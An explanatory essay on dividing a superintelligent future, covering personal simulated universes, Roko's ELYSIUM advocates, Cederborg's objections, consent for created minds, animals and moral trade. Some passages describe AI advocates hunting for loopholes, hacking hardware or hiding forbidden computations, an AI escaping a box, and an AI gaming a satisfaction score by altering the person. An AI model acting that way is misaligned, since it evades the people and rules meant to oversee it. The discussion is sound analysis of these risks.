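In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of giving an AI human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining the results in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the combination. He assumes that someone will solve the first part and tries to skip the second, which he considers the hardest. He takes moral philosophers' failure to solve it after centuries of work, along with impossibility results from voting theory, as a sign that nobody can merge people's preferences without sacrificing somebody's interests.

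Instead, each person would get an *individual simulated universe*, an artificial environment that a superintelligent AI keeps adjusting to fit her own extrapolated volition. It needn't be pleasant or fair. If Ben wants danger, or a rival he can barely beat, his universe supplies them, and he could live in it as a king or as a slave. The people he meets there might be characters with no inner life, as in a video game. (If they did have one, they would need protection themselves.)

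Anna could enter the simulation while robots looked after her biological body, or she could become software. Software is easier to back up, modify and reset to an earlier state, but a person who keeps her body has a stronger claim to be the same person as before. If Anna became software, the AI could also copy her at several ages and give each copy its own universe. Either way, Yampolskiy thinks she should probably forget that she is in a simulation, because knowing might make her feel that nothing outside her own mind is real.

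Separate universes don't make it any easier to find out what one person wants. Early versions might need exact instructions, and he quotes an example from the Open-Source Wish Project, which tried to word common wishes so that nothing could go wrong. Its wish for immortality is a long paragraph that limits how many days of illness are acceptable in a year and lets you change your age by saying a certain phrase five times. He adds that even this is far from foolproof.

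### What people would gain and risk

The main benefit is that nobody has to compromise, even on small details. A simulation can also let people undo choices they regret. And if one person's AI fails, the damage stays inside that person's universe.

That last benefit depends on the AIs failing independently. If they share a design, they may all have the same flaw, and if everyone has moved into a separate world, there may be nobody outside to fix it.

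Yampolskiy himself lists several problems. Some people will want to prevent others from living as they choose, and may try to hack other universes or the *base reality*, the physical world that contains the computers. He expects base reality to be easier to secure once most people and their complicated preferences have left it. A superintelligence would have to serve as its "operating system" and divide resources without creating conflicts. He also thinks researchers should study how living in a "fake" world affects people's well-being, even if the people in it can't tell it from a real one.

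It would be hard to measure how well a universe suits its owner. Anna could rate hers from inside, watch a recording of herself from outside, or try other universes for comparison. But an AI could raise her rating by changing her instead of her world. The proposal assumes the AI wouldn't do this. Yampolskiy also advises against making the universes compete in an evolutionary process, because this could cause conflicts between superintelligences that even the one in charge of base reality couldn't settle.

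People could visit one another's universes. Two people could also share one if they found values that satisfied them both, though it would fit each of them less closely. He therefore wants them to have a "divorce" option.

He calls the arrangement strictly better for everyone except those who value a worse fit for other people. That exception has to cover Anna as well as spiteful people. She has nothing against Ben, but she wants his children to see the stars, and they won't see any in a universe that fits Ben. Her own universe could contain a convincing simulation of Ben under a dark sky. If she had forgotten that her universe was simulated, she would never find out that the real Ben still had his lamps, but it is doubtful whether this would give her what she wanted.

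### What the universes still share

Ben's simulated planet runs on computers, which take up matter and energy that somebody else could use. Even if Anna didn't care how he lived, she might want a bigger world than her share of those resources could run.

Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes. Each trillion comes to about 125 universes for every person now alive. The designers would still have to decide how to divide them. Even if everyone gets an equal share, for example, they have to decide whether Anna gets ten shares when ten copies of her at different ages move into ten universes.

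Separate universes make the problem of combining people's wishes smaller but don't remove it. People no longer need to agree about skies, or about most of what happens in anyone's life, but they still have to agree on how much each person gets, what nobody may do even in her own universe, and who enforces the agreement.

Whoever controls the physical world can impose an answer. Yampolskiy quotes another writer's description of a "Singleton", a power with no rivals that rules the physical world and guards the computers while people live freely in virtual worlds. Such a power could still dim Ben's sky to please Anna if its goal gave weight to her wish.

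### Advocates and their utopias

In October 2024 a LessWrong contributor who writes as Roko proposed a more detailed arrangement called ELYSIUM. Each person gets an *advocate*, a superintelligent AI that represents her extrapolated wishes. The advocate negotiates with other people's advocates and uses her share of resources to build her a personal utopia. People who want to live together can pool their shares.

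The advocates resemble the delegates in parliamentary CEV, except that the delegates have to agree on one plan for everybody. Anna's advocate and Ben's could build their two utopias without agreeing about lighting.

A few rules apply to everyone. Nobody may torture anyone, even in their own utopia. A *cosmic block* limits what people can know about one another. Anyone may destroy a computation in someone else's utopia if they give up an equal amount of their own resources.

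Roko says the point of ELYSIUM is to give people control over places that don't overlap. Some people have preferences about the whole universe, but Roko thinks real life shows these are weaker than the wish for, say, your own volcano lair. That is probably true of most people today, but a volcano lair would use up all of someone's money, and meddling with distant strangers is expensive too. Once everyone has a lair and resources to spare, even a weak preference about strangers may be worth acting on.

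One reader doubted that the advocates would need to bargain over shares, since an aligned superintelligence could impose equal computing budgets. That would settle how resources are divided, but not the other rules.

### Rules against a cleverer opponent

Suppose Steve is a heretic, and a fanatic who wants all heretics punished gets a superintelligent advocate. That advocate now wants to hurt Steve. Cederborg told Roko that, as with a Group AI, Steve's safety depends far more on what this advocate wants to do to him than on the rules that limit it.

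*A necessary membrane formalism feature* makes the general case. A *membrane* is a formally defined boundary around a person, in the spirit of Critch's boundaries. If Steve has an extremely good membrane, an AI outside it can't learn anything about what is inside and never affects what Steve does or experiences. The AI can still hurt him in a sense, by creating minds that he would care about and making them suffer somewhere he will never see. If the fanatic knew Steve well beforehand, the AI can do this without looking inside the membrane.

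Designers could add a rule against this, but a human thought of that loophole, and a cleverer mind would presumably find others. Cederborg compares the situation to keeping an AI in a box, a sealed computer system meant to contain it. If the AI wants to get out, closing every exit that humans can find isn't enough, because it may find another. Making the AI respect membranes doesn't solve the problem either, because it can sincerely want to avoid piercing Steve's membrane and still want to hurt him in ways that don't pierce it.

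ELYSIUM would have many such AIs. If 1% of people had advocates trying to hurt somebody, that would be about 80 million advocates. If each had only a one in a million chance of finding a usable loophole, about 80 would find one on average.

Unlike a prisoner's guards, however, Steve has a superintelligent advocate. It could search for the same loopholes and ask for new rules to close them before anyone used them. That seems to be a real advantage, but it requires that the advocates be able to change the rules after ELYSIUM starts. Steve's advocate also can't object to what it can't detect, and the privacy that protects Ben's utopia from Anna would also hide whatever the fanatic's advocate was doing.

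Extending everyone's membrane to cover whatever they care about would create conflicts like the one over the two temples. Instead, *a necessary membrane formalism feature* recommends extending Steve's membrane to cover the AI's decision about which preferences concerning him to adopt. This would give him the same influence that Cederborg wants to add to parliamentary CEV. Humans would have to write that rule too, and could word it just as badly. But an AI that never adopts the wish to hurt Steve has no reason to look for a loophole.

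Roko replied that influence over the preferences of a single AI would cause much more conflict than control over separate places. The rule would also change the advocate's role. A fanatic's advocate would ignore his wish to punish heretics and represent only his other wishes, and the fanatic would probably notice the omission.

But he wouldn't have agreed to ELYSIUM to begin with. Critch has suggested that boundaries might provide a negotiation baseline that billions of people could accept. Cederborg objects that fanatics would reject any such baseline, just as they would veto every Pareto improvement. If Cederborg is right, some people will live under the common rules without having consented to them, even when everyone has a private utopia.

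### Making the enforcers just as clever

Roko's first answer is that the enforcers can be as capable as the advocates. This helps against an advocate that tries to break the rules by hacking the hardware or hiding forbidden computations, because the enforcers it faces are no longer less capable than it is.

But Cederborg's objection applies even if enforcement is perfect. If an advocate finds something cruel that the rules permit, even a highly intelligent enforcer will allow it. In his main example, the advocate creates a mind that resembles an earlier version of Steve and suffers entirely because of its own thoughts, so nobody inflicts anything on it from outside.

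The enforcers could be told to follow the purpose of the rules rather than their wording, and to stop anything the rule-makers would have wanted to forbid. A superintelligence might do this very well, but it would then be deciding what counts as harm in every utopia, and the designers would have to make sure it judged harm correctly. Separate utopias were supposed to make that kind of shared judgment mostly unnecessary. As Cederborg points out, there would be little to worry about if the rules came from an AI that already prevented everything bad, but nobody has explained how to build one.

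### Forgetting that Steve exists

In a second answer, Roko accepts that the advocate's wishes matter but tries to leave Steve out of them. The cosmic block would keep the fanatic's advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Nothing in the advocate's picture of the world would correspond to Steve, so the advocate couldn't want anything for him, good or bad.

Cederborg had thought the block would hide only what happened inside other people's utopias. In the stronger version, the designers would also have to delete any memories of Steve from a person before extrapolating an advocate from them, because the advocate could learn about Steve from those memories.

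This might work for a personal grudge. If a man hates Steve and nobody else, and then forgets him completely, he has nobody left to hate. (Roko conceded that he might create someone similar and mistreat that person instead.) But forgetting particular people doesn't change the fanatic's wish to see every heretic punished. His advocate would therefore go on looking for heretics, and Cederborg describes several places where it could find clues:

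- Advocates who are arranging for people to live together will presumably exchange detailed personal information about them.
- When advocates bargain over which computations to destroy, they learn about people whose values differ sharply from those of the people they represent.
- Steve has left traces in other people. He may have changed a friend's character, or affected how his family, his colleagues or an online group got on with one another.

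To remove the last kind of clue, the designers would have to alter people who have no quarrel with anyone. Suppose Anna and Ben once almost stopped speaking after an argument about Steve. If they forget him, they must also forget the argument, and neither will understand why they have been so careful with each other since. Their advocates may work out what is missing, in which case the block has failed. If not, the advocates will have to extrapolate Anna and Ben from damaged memories.

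The advocates also can't help decide what people forget, because they don't exist until the forgetting is finished. Unless the designers build another set of AIs to write the rules for deletion, humans have to write them, and those rules are open to the same objection as the others.

### Paying to destroy someone else's computation

ELYSIUM gives some weight to preferences about other people's lives. Under the destruction rule, Anna can put out Ben's lamps if she is willing to give up some of her own resources. Suppose that they have equal shares and that running his lamps takes 1% of his. If she gives up 1% of hers, the lamps go out. Both of them would lose resources, so their advocates would have a reason to bargain first. Roko compares the rule to civil disobedience, in which people accept some loss to themselves in order to protest.

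However, what Anna must give up to destroy Ben's lamps depends on how much computing they need, not on how much Ben cares about them. Suppose that each person's share is worth 10 units of utility and that Anna would have to give up 1% of hers, worth 0.1 units. Ben might lose 4 units if his lamps went out, but Anna would be willing to destroy them if they bothered her by more than 0.1. The computations most at risk would be small ones that matter a great deal to their owners.

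What a person must give up matters even less if he has more resources than he can use. Cederborg gives the example of ten people who need very little and would like to kill anyone who refuses to change her way of life. He says they can do this until nine people have refused, and that they give up almost nothing by doing so.

The arithmetic works if everybody starts with an equal share and each of the ten is content with a tenth of it.

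1. The ten pool their resources, which gives them ten shares.
2. Destroying everything that one other person has costs one share, so destroying nine people costs nine.
3. One share remains, which is a tenth of a share for each of the ten.

In general, if each attacker needs a fraction *f* of a share, *n* attackers can destroy *n*(1 − *f*) other people. That is always fewer than *n*, so a small group can't wipe out a large one. If each of the ten needed half a share, they could destroy only five people. A single attacker who needs a tenth of his share has nine tenths left, which isn't enough to destroy one person who is using all of hers.

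But if the victims also have small needs, one attacker may be enough. Suppose ten people each have a full share and live on a tenth of it. If destroying someone takes resources equal to the computation they are running, not to their whole share, one of the ten can destroy the other nine with 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 of a share and keep the 0.1 he needs. This assumes that the victims can't come back. They still have nine-tenths of their shares unused, so if they have backups and the rules let them restart, the attacker has used up all he had to spare and achieved very little.

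Abundance makes resources easier to divide, but it also makes this problem worse, because people can spare more for attacking others. If everyone had enough resources for 125 universes but lived in only one, a single attacker could use the rest to destroy 124 people.

Roko replied that a world that permits such threats will recreate the worst parts of history, and that ELYSIUM should ban them just as most countries ban extortion. Cederborg answered that the ten aren't bluffing. They would prefer that a person obey, but if she refuses, they would rather kill her than leave her alone, so they will kill her if they can't threaten her.

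Both are partly right. If the ten make threats, they lose resources only when someone refuses, so they can control any number of people who give in. A ban on threats would remove that power, but the ten could still use their nine spare shares to kill nine people.

A majority can do far more. Cederborg imagines that 55% of people have modest needs and would slightly prefer to destroy what the other 45% have. The majority uses up 45% of all resources to destroy the minority's 45%, which leaves the majority with 10% of the total. Each member keeps about 18% of an original share, which is plenty for someone who needs only a tenth of a share.

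Roko thought that such a determined majority would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM if its rules forbade the attack. Cederborg replied that the people alive before ELYSIUM are not extrapolated or coordinated, and may have no idea what their advocates will later want. The majority also has only a weak preference for attacking. It attacks because it gives up nothing it values by doing so, and it has no reason to take a serious risk.

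The designers could give everyone a minimum share that nobody may ever destroy. That would save the nine people and the 45%, if the share covered everything they needed to live. It would also be another common rule, and somebody would have to decide how large the share was and whether Ben could run his lamps on it.

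## People who exist only inside someone else's domain

A guaranteed minimum share would protect Ben, but not necessarily anyone who lives on it with him. Ben has children, and he might also keep a dog or create new conscious beings for company. A shield that stops outsiders from interfering with his lamps also stops them from helping anyone he mistreats.

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) defends separate utopias by pointing out that very isolated people need little policing, because most conflicts are between people who live near each other. That is a good reason to expect less trouble between Anna and Ben once they live on separate planets. But the people in Ben's household still live with him, so they can still come into conflict with him, and the separation leaves them without neighbours to turn to.

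### When most people want to be owners

Arbital describes an extreme case under the heading "selfish bastards". Suppose 90% of extrapolated humanity would endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could create, own and hurt artificial people. The extrapolation has worked properly, so more knowledge or reflection wouldn't change their minds. The people who funded and built the AI are among the 10% who find this appalling.

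This is harsher than Yudkowsky's 2004 case, in which the selfish 80% lost nothing by allowing torture. Here the 90% want to be owners, strongly enough to override a strong minority even in a parliament of delegates.

Suppose everyone starts with an equal share of resources, and the 10% offer all of theirs for a ban on owning people. Each member of the majority would then get about 11% more. If the delegates believe in the lottery, the majority also expects a one in ten chance of a ban without a deal, so they would accept the offer if owning people were worth less than about 12% of a share to them. If it is worth more, the minority has nothing more to offer. Someone who already has more than they can use may also not care about another 11%.

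The number of victims makes no difference to this bargain, because they don't exist yet and have no delegates. If 7.2 billion owners each later created a thousand people, 7.2 trillion people would live under a rule none of them had helped negotiate.

Arbital also explains why the builders' usual reasons for letting humanity decide no longer apply. Being fair to the 90% would be unfair to the artificial people. The builders needn't worry about losing the 90%'s support, because they never had it. And they can't say they are deferring to wiser judgment, because even on reflection they think the 90%'s judgment is worse.

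### Letting the contributors vote

Yudkowsky still doesn't want the builders to choose the future. In 2004 his rule for them was "steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", and he allowed them about three tries at a starting procedure. The check described on Arbital is similar, but it gives the off switch to the contributors' extrapolated volition.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition as though nobody were going to check the result. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes the worry. Otherwise people might adjust their wishes to get past the check, which would then shape the result as well as judging it.
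2. The AI extrapolates the volition of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and lets it vote yes or no. It first removes tactical reasons for voting no, such as hoping for a better result from the next step.
3. After a no, the AI prepares the fallback, which leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote again in the same way.
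4. After a second no, the AI shuts down safely, and the project thinks again or follows a plan agreed beforehand.

Most of humanity has no say in either vote. Suppose Alice didn't contribute, and part of her would gladly rule over everyone else. She demands that the fallback include that part. Yudkowsky answers that she has no consistent grounds for complaint. If acting unilaterally is all right, the contributors may leave that part of her out. If she says fairness obliges them to run the fallback even though they hate the result, he replies that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

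This works well against Alice, but someone who has never wanted to rule anybody could still object that a few researchers and investors get a veto and he doesn't. The contributors might also use the veto badly. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who inspect the result of their own CEV and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. Using the contributors' extrapolated volition should make such mistakes less likely than relying on their first reactions. But if the Greek contributors still approved of slavery after extrapolation, they would not veto it.

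The artificial people get no vote, so they have to rely on the contributors' consciences. The fallback might not help them either. The 90% want rights for themselves, so one of them could care deeply about every living human and still want to own the people he creates. Whether the AI discards that wish depends on whether "others" includes beings who don't exist yet, which the designers have to decide in advance.

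The contributors also vote before the AI has done anything. If the result is a world of closed domains, they have to judge what billions of owners will do inside them, possibly forever.

### A mind that agrees to suffer

The designers could instead require the consent of anyone an owner creates, as Roko's ELYSIUM does. Cederborg replied with the case of OldSteve.

The fanatic in this case believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics like Steve, though he would rather there were no heretics. His advocate therefore designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become under particular circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically agrees to exist. Nobody touches him, but his own thoughts make him suffer terribly. The advocate can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a long time. Steve considers OldSteve a version of himself,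 sees no duty for OldSteve to exist, and would be horrified.

| Rule in ELYSIUM | Why it doesn't stop the advocate |
|---|---|
| Created minds must consent to their creation | OldSteve believes he ought to exist |
| Nobody may torture anyone | His suffering comes from his own thoughts |
| Outsiders may test whether torture is going on | The test finds nobody torturing him |
| Anyone may give up resources to stop a computation | Steve doesn't know about it |

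Roko also mentions rules against using a utopia as a weapon, but doesn't specify them. The advocate may well be breaking such rules, since it creates OldSteve in order to hurt Steve. But the rules would protect Steve rather than OldSteve. If another owner who had never heard of Steve created the same mind as a work of art, it would suffer just as much, though nobody would be using it as a weapon.

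Cederborg's remedy wouldn't help in the artist's case either. It would give Steve a say over the wish to punish him, so the fanatic's advocate would have no reason to create OldSteve. But the artist's wish is about OldSteve, who approves of it.

Consent usually protects people because whoever asks for it can't choose who answers. A surgeon has to ask the patient who is there. But someone creating a mind can search possible minds for one that would say yes. Even if only one miserable mind in a trillion would agree to exist, a superintelligent advocate might find it.

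Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people can engineer consent and that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They tentatively propose that if a mind can judge its own creation, its creators should make it likely to approve. They also propose that creators should avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. The second condition rules out creating OldSteve, whether or not he approves.

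Roko similarly replies that OldSteve should get an honest education about how ELYSIUM works and a chance to opt out. Cederborg answers that OldSteve doesn't lack any information. (Leaving might not help him either, since he would take his thoughts with him.) Roko also suggests backing up informed consent with tests of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. OldSteve would presumably fail, but an advocate could design minds that just pass. If the limit were 10% of a mind's waking life, a thousand minds that were miserable for 9% of it would together suffer as much as 90 minds that were always miserable.

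Roko admits that consent doesn't give a clear boundary. In one example, a man wants a volcano lair full of companions created to be his harem. They agree to this and enjoy their lives, though they would be better off with other company and something else to do. Roko thinks this is arguably a consensual form of harm. But banning it would make the man sad and prevent lives the companions would have been glad to have. Roko expects the problem to be common, because most people with enough resources would want a utopia full of other people who rank below them.

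Roko also sees no hard line between people who unwisely agree to torture and people who willingly submit to somebody. A rule strict enough to prevent every doubtful case would also forbid some lives that the people living them would defend.

### Animals and children

Animals can't consent, and CEV doesn't extrapolate them, though extrapolated humans could choose to give them a say. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to leave the question of citizenship for chimpanzees to the same process. According to Arbital, extrapolating animals too would risk building in a moral mistake. For example, the extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule as God-Emperors over other, suffering animals.

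Yudkowsky concedes that the contributors could use much the same arguments to justify extrapolating only themselves. So a lot depends on his argument from fairness, which is that people who care about animals should use their own bargaining power to protect them. He adds that animals don't sponsor the project and won't get angry if it leaves them out.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the independent researcher Moret replies that small children and people who have never heard of AI are powerless too. Yudkowsky includes them partly because ignoring them would be acting like a jerk, and Moret thinks the same is true of ignoring animals. Moret compares CEV to an AI that extrapolates only men's volition, so that women matter only as much as men care about them. Animals would have even less reason to feel safe, given how people treat them on factory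 farms.

Yudkowsky's argument from fairness also works only if people's wishes about animals count wherever the animals are. Suppose 5% of people care strongly about animals. Before anyone divides the world, they might be able to bargain for a rule that covers every domain. If they fail, and the domains then become immune to outside preferences, each of them can protect only the animals in her own domain. Together they would protect about 5% of all animals, if animals are spread evenly, and Ben's dog would depend entirely on Ben. Extrapolation is supposed to work out, before the division, what people owe to animals. But if it misses something that people discover later, owners who disagree with the discovery can ignore it.

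Animals can suffer even if the owner of their domain isn't cruel. Moret worries that people who find nature beautiful will fill other planets with wildlife, and thinks it plausible that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than good. A ban on cruelty wouldn't cover this suffering because nobody is inflicting it, as with OldSteve.

Moret would extrapolate every sentient being and add new ones as soon as they exist. If Ben created people and hurt them, their volitions would count against his. Moret wouldn't count beings before they exist, because the AI could then create vast numbers of easily pleased minds and serve those instead. But Ben might try something similar by creating eight billion minds that agreed with him about everything. They would make up half of everyone the AI extrapolated if it left animals out.

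Moret expects the volitions already in the system to foresee this and prevent it, which would require controlling what Ben creates on his own planet. Bostrom and Shulman similarly conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy has to either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds.

Moret is also unsure whether anyone should try this in practice. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to notice that they were suffering. Pressing for animals' interests might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off.

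CEV counts the volitions of children who are alive when the AI extrapolates humanity, and if every living person gets a domain, those children get one too. If Ben has a daughter later, her volition was not counted and she has no domain of her own. Unless a common rule gives her a share, she depends on her father as completely as the companions depend on the man with the volcano lair.

### Rules that apply inside every domain

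In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines a world of many small societies with different ways of life, where people choose the one that suits them. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov, a central body that may override these societies to guarantee everyone's right to leave. Under this rule, Ben could run his planet almost as he liked, but he couldn't keep anyone there who wanted to go.

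The right to leave is least useful to people who don't know they have it. In a passage that Roko quotes, Alexander says that an abused child may be too young to realise that escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray the family. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on raising children. It also sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and explain where to go if they want to leave.

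People who leave their creator's domain also need something to live on. If each got a full share from a common pool, one owner could halve everybody else's share by creating eight billion people who then left. If creators had to provide the shares themselves, Ben would think harder before creating anyone, but he would also have a reason to make sure the people he created never wanted to leave.

| Common rule | Whom it could fail | What the owner has to accept |
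|---|---|---|
| No cruelty | OldSteve, wild animals | Checks on how he treats others |
| Consent to creation | Minds designed to say yes | A review before he creates anyone |
| A limit on misery | Minds that just pass the test | Checks on how others feel |
| A right to leave | Animals, infants, anyone whose misery would go with them | Visits from outsiders and an open exit |

All four rules require someone to look inside the domain. Bostrom and Shulman think society will have to monitor even privately owned computers, because an owner could create, imprison and abuse digital minds without outsiders noticing. They suggest an equivalent of child protective services. To preserve privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind with full access that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it works.

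An inspector like this could get help for Ben's household without telling Anna anything else about his planet. That would protect his privacy, but other people would still decide what counts as a crime. If Anna persuaded enough of them that it is cruel to raise a child without stars, the inspector would have to report him.

A right to leave would interfere with Ben less. The visiting teacher would tell his daughter that other planets have dark skies, and she could move to one when she was old enough. Ben would keep his lamps, but he would have to let a stranger tell his children what they were missing. Anna would get part of what she wants.

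## What a fair division would leave unmet

Most of Anna's wish would still fail, even if every domain were perfectly secure. Suppose that nobody can reach Ben's planet through a loophole, nobody suffers on it, and Anna's own planet is just as safe. Four kinds of wish would still go unmet for at least some of the people who have them:

- Wishes for a large part of the universe. Someone who wants there to be as many happy people as possible won't stop at one planet.
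- Wishes about what happens everywhere. Anna wants every child to see the stars, and Ben's children are out of her reach.
- Wishes for something shared, such as a language that everyone speaks or a good cause that nobody would pay for alone.
- Wishes for the company of particular people, who may not want to come.

Domain owners could satisfy some of these wishes by trading with one another. How much trade can help depends largely on how much people want beyond a comfortable life.

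### Eight billion equal shares

The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so an equal share for each of eight billion people would be about 12.5 stars. Whether that is a lot depends on how a person's satisfaction grows with what she has. Suppose one star is enough for a comfortable life, and the whole galaxy is the most anyone could have.

| How satisfaction grows | How much of her ideal she gets from 12.5 stars |
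|---|---|
| It stops growing at one star | All of it |
| It starts at one star and rises equally with every tenfold increase | 10% |
| It rises with the square root of the number of stars | 0.001% |
| It rises in proportion to the number of stars | One eight-billionth |

An equal division gives everyone the same number of stars. People in the first row lose nothing by sharing, but those in the last row get almost nothing they want. Someone in the last row may want a galaxy for other people's sake. If he wants it full of happy families, an equal division rules out nearly all of those families.

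Most people today seem to belong near the top of the table, but in *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give a reason to expect some of them to move down it as they get richer. Once people have satisfied every wish that levels off, they can only spend the rest of their wealth on wishes that don't. Those may be generous, but someone might also think 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as good as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to himself. Great wealth doesn't seem to have made people very generous so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

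People also disagree about whether shares should start out equal. The commenter on Arbital who doubted that everyone would settle on equal weights imagines becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk. The dictator could divide everything equally or leave everyone with what they already have, and the commenter thinks people could justifiably object to either. The commenter suggests a different default, giving each person enough influence that nobody has a reason to fight the project.

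That is easy to do for people who only want to live well. A billionaire would be far richer with 12.5 stars than with everything on Earth. But suppose she wants to influence what humanity becomes, and now controls a millionth of the world's wealth. An equal division would cut her share to one eight-billionth, reducing her influence by a factor of 8,000. Giving everybody more stars wouldn't help, because her share of the total would stay the same. This is why the commenter expects wishes about the world to conflict even when there is plenty for everyone.

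### Why splitting the difference can please nobody

Instead of dividing the world, Anna and Ben could agree on a half-lit sky for both planets. Arbital has an example that shows what can go wrong with this sort of compromise. A scientist called Millikan believes that an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10<sup>−28</sup> grams, and a colleague called Nannikan believes that it is 9.1 × 10<sup>−34</sup>. They could program an AI to believe the value halfway between them in powers of ten, 9.1 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. Both would be unhappy with this, because each would think the AI was wrong by a factor of a thousand. (Millikan, as it happens, is right.)

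Arbital recommends that Millikan and Nannikan agree on a method instead, and let the AI work out the mass from the evidence. CEV is meant to be a similar method for moral questions. Agreeing on a method works well for Millikan and Nannikan because one of them will change his mind when he sees the evidence, but Anna and Ben already have all the evidence and still want different skies.

But they can divide, which the scientists can't do because electrons have the same mass everywhere. One planet can have Anna's favourite sky and the other Ben's, even if one is dark and the other bright. Suppose Anna scores her own favourite sky 1, Ben's 0 and a half-lit sky *m*. Let *w* be the fraction of her concern that goes to her own planet, with the rest going to Ben's. Two half-lit planets give her *m* and a division gives her *w*, so she prefers to divide whenever *w* is greater than *m*.

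A half-lit sky hides most of the stars, so *m* might be only 0.1. Anna would then prefer a division even if four-fifths of her concern were for Ben's planet. If they disagreed about temperature instead, with Anna preferring 18 degrees and Ben 22, both might be quite happy with 20. If *m* were therefore 0.8, averaging would be better for Anna unless she cared more than four times as much about her own planet as about Ben's.

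Neither arrangement helps a person who thinks that a single lit planet spoils the whole universe. She might prefer one coin toss to decide every sky. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two people who can spend a Sunday afternoon on separate good causes or work together on one. Each would slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. Suppose working alone is worth 10 to each, and working together is worth 18 to the person whose project they choose and 9 to the other. Neither will agree outright to join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 13.5 on average to each. They could also take turns if they meet every week, or the one whose project is chosen could move some of her donations to a cause the other prefers.

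Gambling over resources is a bad idea for people who get less satisfaction from each additional unit. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers racing to build advanced AI, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If each power values every tenfold increase equally, it would value the race the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. But a power that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would find the race and the agreement almost equally good. Tomasik had already argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that rivals with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything.

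### Paying Ben to turn off his lamps

Suppose darkness on Ben's planet is worth 10 units of resources to Anna and that turning off his lamps would cost him 1. She has no right to make him do it, but she can offer to pay. Any price between 1 and 10 leaves them both better off. At a price of 4, for example, Anna gains 6 and Ben gains 3.

Ord calls this *moral trade*, which is trade made possible by people's different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals and Paul is a meat-eater who worries about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Neither changes the other's mind, but both think the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade. In another example, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher is about to give the same amount to one for gun control.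 The donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

A price protects Ben in a way that a vote doesn't. If keeping his lamps is worth 11 to him, Anna can't make an offer that suits them both, and the lamps stay on. Under majority rule, a majority's weak preference can override a minority's strong one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give bans on psychedelic drugs as an example. The destruction rule in ELYSIUM also lacks this protection, since Anna could use it to put out Ben's lamps without his agreement.

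Anna's wish is hard to satisfy because it covers everyone. Suppose her share is worth 100 units and there are eight billion lit planets. Even if every owner would accept 1 unit, her whole share would darken only a hundred of them. If a tenth of humanity shared her wish, those 800 million people would have to pay the owners of the other 7.2 billion planets, which comes to 9 units each. They could have dark skies everywhere for less than a tenth of what they own, as long as they all paid and no owner held out for more.

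Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, which he divides into two parts. *Factual trust* is Anna's confidence that Ben is keeping the lamps off. People can already strengthen that confidence with receipts, penalties or money held by a third party, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make contracts that nobody can break.

*Counterfactual trust* is her confidence that he would have kept them on if she hadn't paid. Ord thinks contract law can't help with this, and Paul himself may not know whether he would have given up meat anyway. An AI that can extrapolate people could probably estimate this well. But if Ben knows that people will pay him to give up a taste, he has a reason to acquire it.

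### When trade recovers most of what people want

Trade works best between people in the first row of the table and people in the last. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, recognisable society, while a small group wants the greatest total happiness. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted if the majority had the Milky Way and the small group had all the other galaxies within reach.

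*Stratified Utopia*, a LessWrong essay, extends this idea to a series of shells around the Earth. The innermost shell holds ordinary life, without factory farming or extreme poverty. The shells farther out hold people who live for centuries, then virtual worlds, then minds that aren't human at all. The essay estimates that ordinary wishes would be about 99% satisfied using 1% of the universe, and that more ambitious ones would be 99% satisfied using the rest. It gives an outcome like this only about a 5% chance.

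Suppose people can trade their equal shares, and that 99% of them need only one star while the other 1% value stars in proportion to their number. The first group can sell 11.5 stars each in return for things they care about more, such as a place near Earth or an earlier start. The 80 million buyers would then have about 92 billion stars between them, or 1,150 each.

How much that is worth to them depends on whether they agree with each other. If they all want to build the same thing, each gets about 92% of her ideal, because a star her neighbour uses is as good to her as one she uses herself. If each wants something that nobody else values, she gets 92 times as much as before, but that is still only 1,150 of the 100 billion stars, or about one 87-millionth of her ideal.

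A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expects this sort of disagreement among the ambitious. Many people would care about filling distant space with happy beings and wouldn't give most of it to an abstract goal that involved no conscious beings, so the outer region would end up divided among many rival groups.

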